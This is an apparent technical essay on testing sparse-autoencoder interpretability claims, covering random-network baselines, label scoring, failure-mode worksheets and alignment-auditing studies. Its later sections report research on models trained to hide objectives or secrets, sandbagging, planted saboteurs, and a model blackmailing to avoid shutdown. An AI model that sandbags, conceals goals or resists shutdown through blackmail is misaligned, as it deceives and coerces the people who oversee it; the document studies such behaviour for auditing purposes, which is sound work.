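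The runs being compared also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If an analyst finds matching latents in two of them, the shared seed may be part of the reason, so a fair test would require training another SAE from a different seed.

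## Dictionaries built from random networks and random directions

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an analyst should have nothing to enter for it in a failure-mode worksheet. But an SAE trained on such a network still produces latents, and a labelling model still writes labels for them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that these labels often scored about as well as those for a trained model.

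### Labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of the models, which differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
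| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own random starting values | Pythia's own random starting values |
| Noise control | Fresh random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

To score a latent, a language model wrote a label from passages that activated it. The same model then received passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. The randomised versions' explained variance was broadly closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

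The label score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On a billion-parameter Pythia model, an SAE with a very small dictionary and four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse, but its labels scored about the same.

In the version with every weight re-randomised, one latent in layer 20 activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label was about people or entities with authority over something. An analyst who trusted that label might record that the network misclassifies an orchestra in Starkville, Mississippi, as an authority figure. But the latent only tracks a token, and a network with random weights has no learned concept of authority.

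### How text alone produces latents

Text has a sparse structure before any network processes it, because each token is one of many thousands and most words are rare. Let $z$ be a list of a token's features, nearly all of them zero, and let the embedding give each feature a direction, so that $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The list $z$ hasn't changed, so the features are as sparse as before and only their directions are different. An SAE can learn the new directions. The residual stream also carries each embedding forward into later layers, which may be why "Stark" still had its own latent in layer 20.

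Real layers also include nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small untrained network, the output was fairly sparse whether or not the input had been. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In randomised models it was generally lower. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had the highest entropy and almost useless labels.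 But only the trained model had latents that activated on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents in five models, reports that latents for a single token and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. A large number of them in a late layer would therefore be suspicious.

Some researchers thought the result was evidence against the scoring method more than against SAEs. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of label to get right. Another was willing to bet that good SAEs find much worse latents in random networks than in real ones.

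Bricken and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and published the resulting latents in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Many of these latents responded to single tokens, but the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. Agreement between SAE training runs can also help distinguish a trained network from a randomised one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs trained on a randomised GPT-2 also had labels that scored well, but their latents did not recur when training was repeated with another seed.

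### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their frozen-decoder baseline, each latent has a fixed random direction, but the encoder can still learn when to activate it. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move while keeping its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the latents' thresholds and directions.

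They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests. The first scored labels much as Heap and colleagues did. The second, sparse probing, tested whether a classifier could recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents. The third, causal editing, copied latent values from one word to another. For example, copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and preserving the others.

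The headline scores were close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But they do not all belong to the same baseline. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
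|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing, where it scored 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to move Paris to Japan but would preserve every other fact. In layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. The test probably doesn't work in that layer, so we can learn little about random directions from the tie.

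The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a real feature perpendicular to it. Training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with $r$, so the rule allows it, but it also has a cosine of 0.6 with the real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of being within 0.8 of any given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close. The encoder is also trained without this restriction, and it alone determines when a latent activates. Since the label describes when the latent activates, a good label for a soft-frozen latent may describe something the SAE learned about the network.

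A tighter limit is a fairer test. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, single-latent probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. The editing score held up well, given that a latent could now have a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The frozen encoder's results are harder to dismiss, because random weights determine what its latents respond to. About 30% of its latents still had label scores above 0.7, and its best single latents did better than chance at probing, though with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

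Saying that the random baselines match trained SAEs overstates the overall result. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. The remaining comparisons don't establish that the two are equal, because each used only three training runs.

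Noise in the tests makes small gaps hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times and estimated that two single-latent probing scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap of 0.03 is smaller than that. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can reliably detect a difference of 0.004, so repeating the frozen baselines on it would be more informative. Two other common scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer, so an analyst who relied on them could prefer an untrained dictionary.

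Random directions can approximate activations well, partly because a large dictionary offers so many combinations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared trained and random dictionaries for image models. Sums of random directions could approximate the trained dictionary well, but sums of trained directions approximated the random one poorly. A frozen decoder can therefore approximate many activations even if the network uses none of its directions.

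### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They favoured the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, giving each one 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

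| SAE design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features' frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Most of the features they recovered were among the most common, which were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

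This test crowds 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Random directions in that space have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 features of strength 1 typically put about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ along the direction of an absent feature. By chance, around 40 of the 3,180 absent features would measure 1 or more, as if they were present. But crowding can't fully explain the failures, because top-k SAEs recovered nearly everything from the equally common features.

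Korznikov and colleagues attribute top-k's success to its strict limit on the number of latents per activation. BatchTopK's limit is an average, so it can use 30 latents on one activation and 10 on another, which makes it easier to get good reconstructions from wrong directions. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. Top-k's advantage may also be specific to the artificial data. On real activations from Gemma, frozen versions of the top-k SAE were again competitive with the trained one.

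In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over. They improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true directions.

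Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data and found Matryoshka the worst and top-k the best. The two groups used different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include top-k, so it is unclear which design an analyst should choose. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs with 20 active latents, the designs that explained more variance also recovered features better, so explained variance was of some use in comparing them. But BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance even though the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was only 0.32.

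### What a tie with a random baseline means

Good scores don't validate a dictionary if one built from a random network, or a half-random SAE, scores as well. The trained latents could still be meaningful, though. Heap and colleagues averaged scores over 100 latents per SAE, and two dictionaries can have the same average even if one contains mostly latents for single tokens and the other also contains a latent for economic development. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

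A latent can also describe something real that training didn't create. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words of a review carry a lot of information about its tone, and that information can survive a pass through random layers. The probes detected real information, but their success wasn't evidence that training had created it.

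A latent's effect on the output is better evidence than a good label score. An SAE is trained without information from later layers, so if strengthening a latent changes the model's text as its label would lead us to expect, the text statistics alone can't explain the change. The ablation of the "short" latent was a test of this kind. It showed that Gemma was using the first-letter information inside that latent, which a good label score could not have shown.

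### Building a control list

An analyst can test a whole worksheet in the same way. Before looking at any results, the analyst writes down the rule for making an entry. For example, the rule might require that a latent's label names a hazard, scores at least 0.8, and fails to fit one of the latent's strong activations. The analyst then randomises the network's weights, trains an SAE of the same design on the same text, labels its latents with the same model, applies the same rule and counts the entries. The randomised network has learned no behaviour that could fail, so any entries come from the text, the SAE or the labelling.

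Suppose the real network gives 200 entries, and the analyst makes 20 control lists:

| Type of latent | Entries for the real network | Average entries per control list |
|---|---|---|
| Active on one token | 120 | 131 |
| Active on several tokens | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 135 |

The totals suggest that the procedure could produce about two-thirds of the list without any learning, but splitting the entries by type is more useful. The list has no more single-token entries than the control lists do, so their number is not evidence of learned faults. We would expect a random network to produce only about 4 in 80 of the entries for several tokens, so the analyst should investigate those first. A single-token entry can still be genuine, but it needs other evidence, such as an effect on the output.

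*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for testing whether such a difference could be chance. With $B$ randomised networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of control lists with at least as many entries}}{B + 1}$$

If none of the 20 control lists has 80 entries for several tokens, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only one control list, $p$ can't be below 0.5, but the list would still reveal whether the procedure finds 200 faults in a random network. Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma and Llama SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training 20 of that size would take ten days, plus time for labelling.

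Strict criteria can bring the number of features found in a randomised model close to zero. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE, and repeated the search on randomised copies. Of 175 candidates, none passed in the randomised Qwen and Gemma, and 11 passed in the randomised Mistral. An unsupervised search of the randomised Mistral found one apparent feature, whose tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

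What to randomise depends on what the analyst wants to rule out. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers shows what the procedure finds without learning in those layers. Randomising the embeddings too removes everything the network has learned, including which words are similar. The noise control tests the labelling, since no label should fit a latent when the same word has a different embedding each time.

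None of these controls can fill in the worksheet's effect columns, because a random network's output is wrong on almost every token anyway. For those columns, the analyst can keep the real network and randomise the direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws random directions that match the variances and correlations of the network's activations, then puts them through the same procedure as the direction under study. If steering with these random directions produces the harmful output as often as steering with the latent, the analyst has no reason to attribute the output to the latent.

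A control list also misses SAE errors that depend on something the network has learned, such as the S latent failing to activate on "short". A fully randomised Gemma probably has no direction for first letters, so its SAE would have no S latent and this error would not appear on the control list.

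## Deciding which fault to enter in a failure-mode list

The cases so far needed different tests, and in six of the ten below the first explanation was wrong.

| Observation | First explanation | Deciding test | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for Bible verses are active when Llama compares 9.11 with 9.8 | Llama orders decimals like verse numbers | Ablating the neurons raised accuracy by 21 points | Network |
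| "Known answer" units suppress a refusal, and Claude invents a paper | A familiar name switches off the refusal | Activating the units made Claude invent a sport for an unknown name | Network, probably |
| Some latents are strongly active when a robot carries nothing to a bowl | The robot's model represents an object that isn't there | Further training against those latents reduced the error | Network, probably |
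| A coffee latent is active on "coffin" | Llama confuses coffins with coffee | Suppressing the latent changed "coffin" to "casket" | Label |
| The S latent is silent on "short" | The layer does not represent the letter | A probe read the letter, and ablation found it in another latent | SAE |
| 3,176 crosscoder latents have almost no base direction | Chat tuning added 3,176 concepts | Fitting the latents to the base model's activations | Crosscoder, for 2,132 of them |
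| Removing one latent raises GPT-2's perplexity by 17% | The latent is a vital part of GPT-2 | Removing only the part that other latents normally cancel did most of the damage | SAE |
| Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens | SAE training produces them | They disappeared only when researchers removed their subspace from the activations | No fault |
| A latent for "authority" is active on "Starkville" | The network misclassifies an orchestra | The network had random weights | Label |
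| Gemma fails at verb agreement without the SAE's residual | The latents lack a feature for plural subjects | Restoring three latents repaired the behaviour | Undetermined |

Researchers tend to publish surprising cases, so six in ten is not an error rate. But the evidence for all three network faults came from changing the network or its activity. No label, probe or reconstruction error established a network fault by itself in these cases.

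### What each test can rule out

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the label on new inputs | A hasty description | Whether the network uses the latent |
| Probing the raw activations | That the layer lacks the information | Whether later layers use it |
| Inspecting the residual | That the SAE dropped a distinction, if no trace of it is there | Whether the SAE mixed it into the wrong latents |
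| Intervening in the original network | That the unit has no effect on the output | Whether the unit is one feature, and whether the intervention did other damage |
| Retraining the SAE with another seed | That the latent depends on the random start | Errors that the training objective produces every time |
| Repeating the procedure on a randomised network | That the procedure needs a trained network to produce such entries | SAE errors that involve something the network has learned |

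Label checks take the least effort of these, but it is easy to expect too much of them. EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the popular labelling library Delphi, treats a label as a classifier that predicts when a latent is active. A good label has high recall and precision, but neither is calculated from the network's output.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder latents that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second latent feeds into later latents for writing colours as codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

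The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the output, and a language model tried to identify it. Given the texts that most activate each latent, the model scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. Adding the words each latent promotes and the later latents it influences improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, but it suggests that an analyst who chose among similar labels without intervening would do little better than chance.

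More careful labelling may not help much. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that labels from human experts scored 58%, compared with 82% for an AI agent's labels and 84% for Delphi's. The post describes this as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the score. But the experts had also used steering, so some of their labels may have described what a latent does, which would not help on a test of when it activates.

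### An order for the tests

Two of the tests examine the whole dictionary, so the analyst needs to run them only once. These are the control lists from randomised networks and a second SAE from a different seed. They take hours or days of computing, but they tell the analyst which kinds of entry deserve suspicion before anyone spends time on single rows. For each row, the following order puts the cheap tests first:

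1. Write down the observation without a cause, such as "latent 12 was active on photograph 87", together with the function that the specification sets.
2. Check the photograph, then check the label on near misses.
3. Run the unaltered network on the same inputs and record its output.
4. Train a probe on the raw activations. If it succeeds where the latent fails, look for the missing information in the residual and in other latents.
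5. Change the activation in the original network, keeping the SAE's residual in place, and compare the result with an equally large change in a random direction.
6. Enter the fault in the network's list, the tool's list or both, or mark it as undetermined.

An agent could help find near misses for the second step. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one that proposes competing explanations of a latent and writes prompts to test them against each other.

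The third step comes before the probe because it is quick and gives the analyst most of what the severity score requires. If the output is wrong, the failure belongs in the list even if the dictionary is faulty, and only the cause of the failure is in doubt.

### One row worked through

Suppose a company makes a cat flap with a camera and an image network that opens it for cats. An analyst finds that the "cat" latent is active on 30 of 100 photographs of raccoons. In the first draft of the row, the analyst writes that the network mistakes raccoons for cats. The company plans to alert the owner whenever a "ringed tail" latent is active, so the analyst assumes that somebody would notice most intruders and gives detection a 3. The numbers are illustrative.

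Two of the 30 photographs were misfiled and show cats, which leaves 28 of the 98 raccoons. The label is accurate for foxes and small dogs. When the analyst runs the whole network, the flap opens for only three of the 98 raccoons, and the tail is out of view in all three pictures.

A probe on the raw activations classifies the other 25 as raccoons. But the "ringed tail" latent does not activate on any of the 28, including the 25 with visible tails, and a second probe detects the tail in the residual. Removing the tail's direction from the network's activations opens the flap for 22 of the 25, while removing a random component of the same size opens it for none. The network therefore has a strong "cat" signal on these raccoons, and a later correction depends on detecting the tail.

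| | Before attribution | After attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Network mistakes raccoons for cats | Flap opens for a raccoon whose tail is out of view |
| Evidence | Latent active on 30 of 100 | Flap opened for 3 of 98 |
| Severity | 7 | 7 |
| Occurrence | 7 | 4 |
| Detection | 3 | 9 |
| Risk priority number | 147 | 252 |

The failure is about a tenth as common as the analyst first thought, but its total score has gone up. The planned alert would miss all three intruders, so the detection score of 3 no longer holds. Sending the owner a photograph whenever the flap opens at night might bring the detection score back to 3 and the total score down to 84. The probable cause is a shortage of training pictures with hidden tails, which the company could test by adding some and retraining the network.

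### The tool's own faults, and undetermined ones

The "ringed tail" latent's failure to activate belongs in a separate list. If the company used the SAE only for analysis, this fault could at worst lead a developer to make the wrong repair. But a latent that triggers alerts is part of the product, like the alarm for deceptive behaviour.

Burton gives a reason to treat the two uses differently. On this account, a safety failure requires both a wrong output from the model and a later safeguard that doesn't compensate for it, so an analysis has to cover the safeguard too. Qi and colleagues similarly separate faults in a model's development, which can't cause an accident directly, from faults in the running system, and trace links between them.

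An entry in the tool's list should name the SAE's version, the network it was trained on, and any alarm that relies on it. The version matters because a change of SAE can look like a change in the network. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) imagine a system whose error rate rises after somebody replaces a sensor. Recalibrating the sensor removes the errors, so the system's internal representation never needed revising. If a "deception" latent becomes more active after a company retrains both its network and its SAE, an analyst can run the new SAE on stored activations from the old network. If the latent is just as active there, the new SAE is the likelier cause.

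Raynal and colleagues also allow "non-determined" as a result when the evidence fits several explanations. They then require a test for which those explanations predict different outcomes. If the test doesn't distinguish between them, the analyst must record that instead of counting the result as support. They have not yet tested the framework on real systems, but the rule suits the verb-agreement case in Gemma, where several explanations of the residual's role still fit the evidence.

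An entry marked "undetermined" needs supporting detail, or analysts will put every difficult case in that category. It could list the explanations that haven't been ruled out, the test that would distinguish them, and a provisional severity based on the worst of them. A possible failure to refuse a poison request would then keep a high severity while the analyst checks whether the apparent failure is an SAE error.

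### Estimating how many failures are missing

Suppose analysts build two dictionaries for the same network, each yields 100 candidate failures, and 30 candidates appear in both lists. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 100. If 30 of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of the fish in the lake:

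$$\hat{N} = \frac{100 \times 100}{30} \approx 333$$

The two failure lists contain 170 different candidates, so this estimate would leave about 163 undiscovered. But the method assumes that every candidate is a real failure. Suppose 60 entries in each list are artefacts that appear in only one dictionary. Each list then has 40 real failures, 30 of them shared, and the estimated total drops to 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53, so the artefacts had inflated it about sixfold. Artefacts that appear in both lists would also distort the estimate, by increasing the overlap.

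The method also assumes that a fish caught once is no easier to catch again. Two SAEs of the same design violate this assumption because they tend to miss the same rare features. Suppose, again for illustration, that another 400 failures involve features too rare for either dictionary. The true total is then about 450, but the estimate is still 53. The two lists together contain 50 real failures, so they would look nearly complete. Filtering them would not reveal the other 400, because those failures are on neither list.

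A second list from behavioural tests would at least have different blind spots. But it wouldn't make the estimate reliable, because failures that are rare in text may be hard to find with either method.

### Defects that researchers planted

Planting a defect avoids part of this problem because the researchers know what there is to find. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result doesn't show how much an SAE contributed, because the exercise compared teams, not tools.

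AI agents later attempted the same audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to success. In one run, the output of an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. The researchers had used this audit while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high.

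Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared SAEs directly with other methods. They trained models to hide one of three things: a secret word, an encoded instruction, or the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. These are its scores out of 100 when the question asked for the secret directly:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
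|---|---|---|---|
| The question and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Labels of active SAE latents | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Words closest to the SAE latents' directions | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Words closest to the raw activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| A reply that began with words such as "My secret is" | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A user's message written by the model itself | 7 | 97 | 98 |

SAE labels helped greatly with gender, but the two methods in the last rows did better without using the model's internals. On ordinary requests for hints, the auditor guessed the secret word 42% of the time unaided and 85% with words from the SAE. Words from the raw activations worked equally well. An earlier study of the same game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found a single latent that matched the hidden word "smile".

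Cywiński and colleagues also measured how much a false lead hurts an audit. With hints alone, the auditor succeeded 42% of the time. When they added irrelevant words from an SAE applied to the original model, which had no secret, the auditor's success rate fell to 9%.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden bias against AI regulation. An investigating agent that could only chat with the models found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings for the target model to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

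SAEs helped in one of the cases. With chat alone, the agent detected the bias against regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE latents about governance and regulation, it succeeded in 8, and with each of three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, latents about competitive programming pointed towards a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent didn't form that hypothesis and asked general questions about puzzles instead.

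These success rates don't penalize false leads, because the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. A failure-mode list with only one real fault in ten entries would be much less satisfactory. Including models with no defect is a better check on false leads. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

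Defenders did worse when an opposing team tried to fool them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below their ability. The team classified one model correctly, and two once it was allowed to train the models. It did not use SAEs, but the researchers tried them afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

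Some of the most active latents in the two sandbagging models concerned errors, hedging and refusal, which might suggest sandbagging. But the most active latent in the original Llama during the same tests was about refusing an unethical request, even though Llama refused nothing. An auditor who saw this could well have wrongly concluded that Llama was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided about whether SAEs would have helped.

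### How far planted defects resemble natural ones

Hit rates depend on how researchers plant the defect. Cywiński and colleagues found in an earlier draft that training on too narrow a set of examples biased the model's activations towards the secret word, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

Careless training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used the logit lens on 19 small models with planted quirks. This tool converts a middle layer's activation into the words the model would favour if that layer were its last. It revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They did not run this comparison with SAEs, but a damaged model could also partly explain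 an SAE's low hit rate.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that models already showed instead of planting it. Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They concluded that the original names had caused the error.

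They then asked another model to predict, from the original conversation, whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Neither SAE latents nor two other tools that describe activations improved its predictions. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier games with planted defects. The descriptions sometimes supplied useful facts, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains.

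This test is evidence against filling in the cause column from a list of active latents. The tools in it could only read activations, so the result doesn't apply to ablation or steering. The renaming experiment also shows that an analyst can sometimes find a cause in the input without examining the network's internals.

### Latents in a safety argument

On a more favourable view, developers can use latents to decide where to look, then test what they suggest against the model's behaviour. The bottled-water audit worked this way. Anthropic also compared several latents related to desperation in a test where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened, and its connections to later latents had suggested that it would. A developer could monitor that latent, though strengthening it doesn't show that the model would ever activate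 it so strongly unaided.

Latents may add little even as hints. Barez and colleagues note that current interpretability tools have not given investigating agents clear gains, and that agents can work from behaviour alone. The *AuditBench* results support this for SAEs on average. But a few hints can still be useful even if latents add little on average, and if somebody checks the hints, an incorrect one wastes only time.

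A claim that the list is complete has no such check. Taylor and colleagues say that auditing games expose weaknesses in methods but do not provide a reliable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their games used one team of defenders and ten models in total, too few to estimate a detection rate. Even a high detection rate on planted defects would apply only to natural defects that are equally easy to find.

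Burton's approach supports a more modest claim. It sets an acceptable failure rate for the whole system, measures the actual rate on representative inputs, and supports that measurement with evidence about particular weaknesses inside the model. A developer could use a confirmed row from a latent as evidence of such a weakness, for example to justify extra tests on raccoons with hidden tails, but could not use the absence of a row to justify skipping a test.
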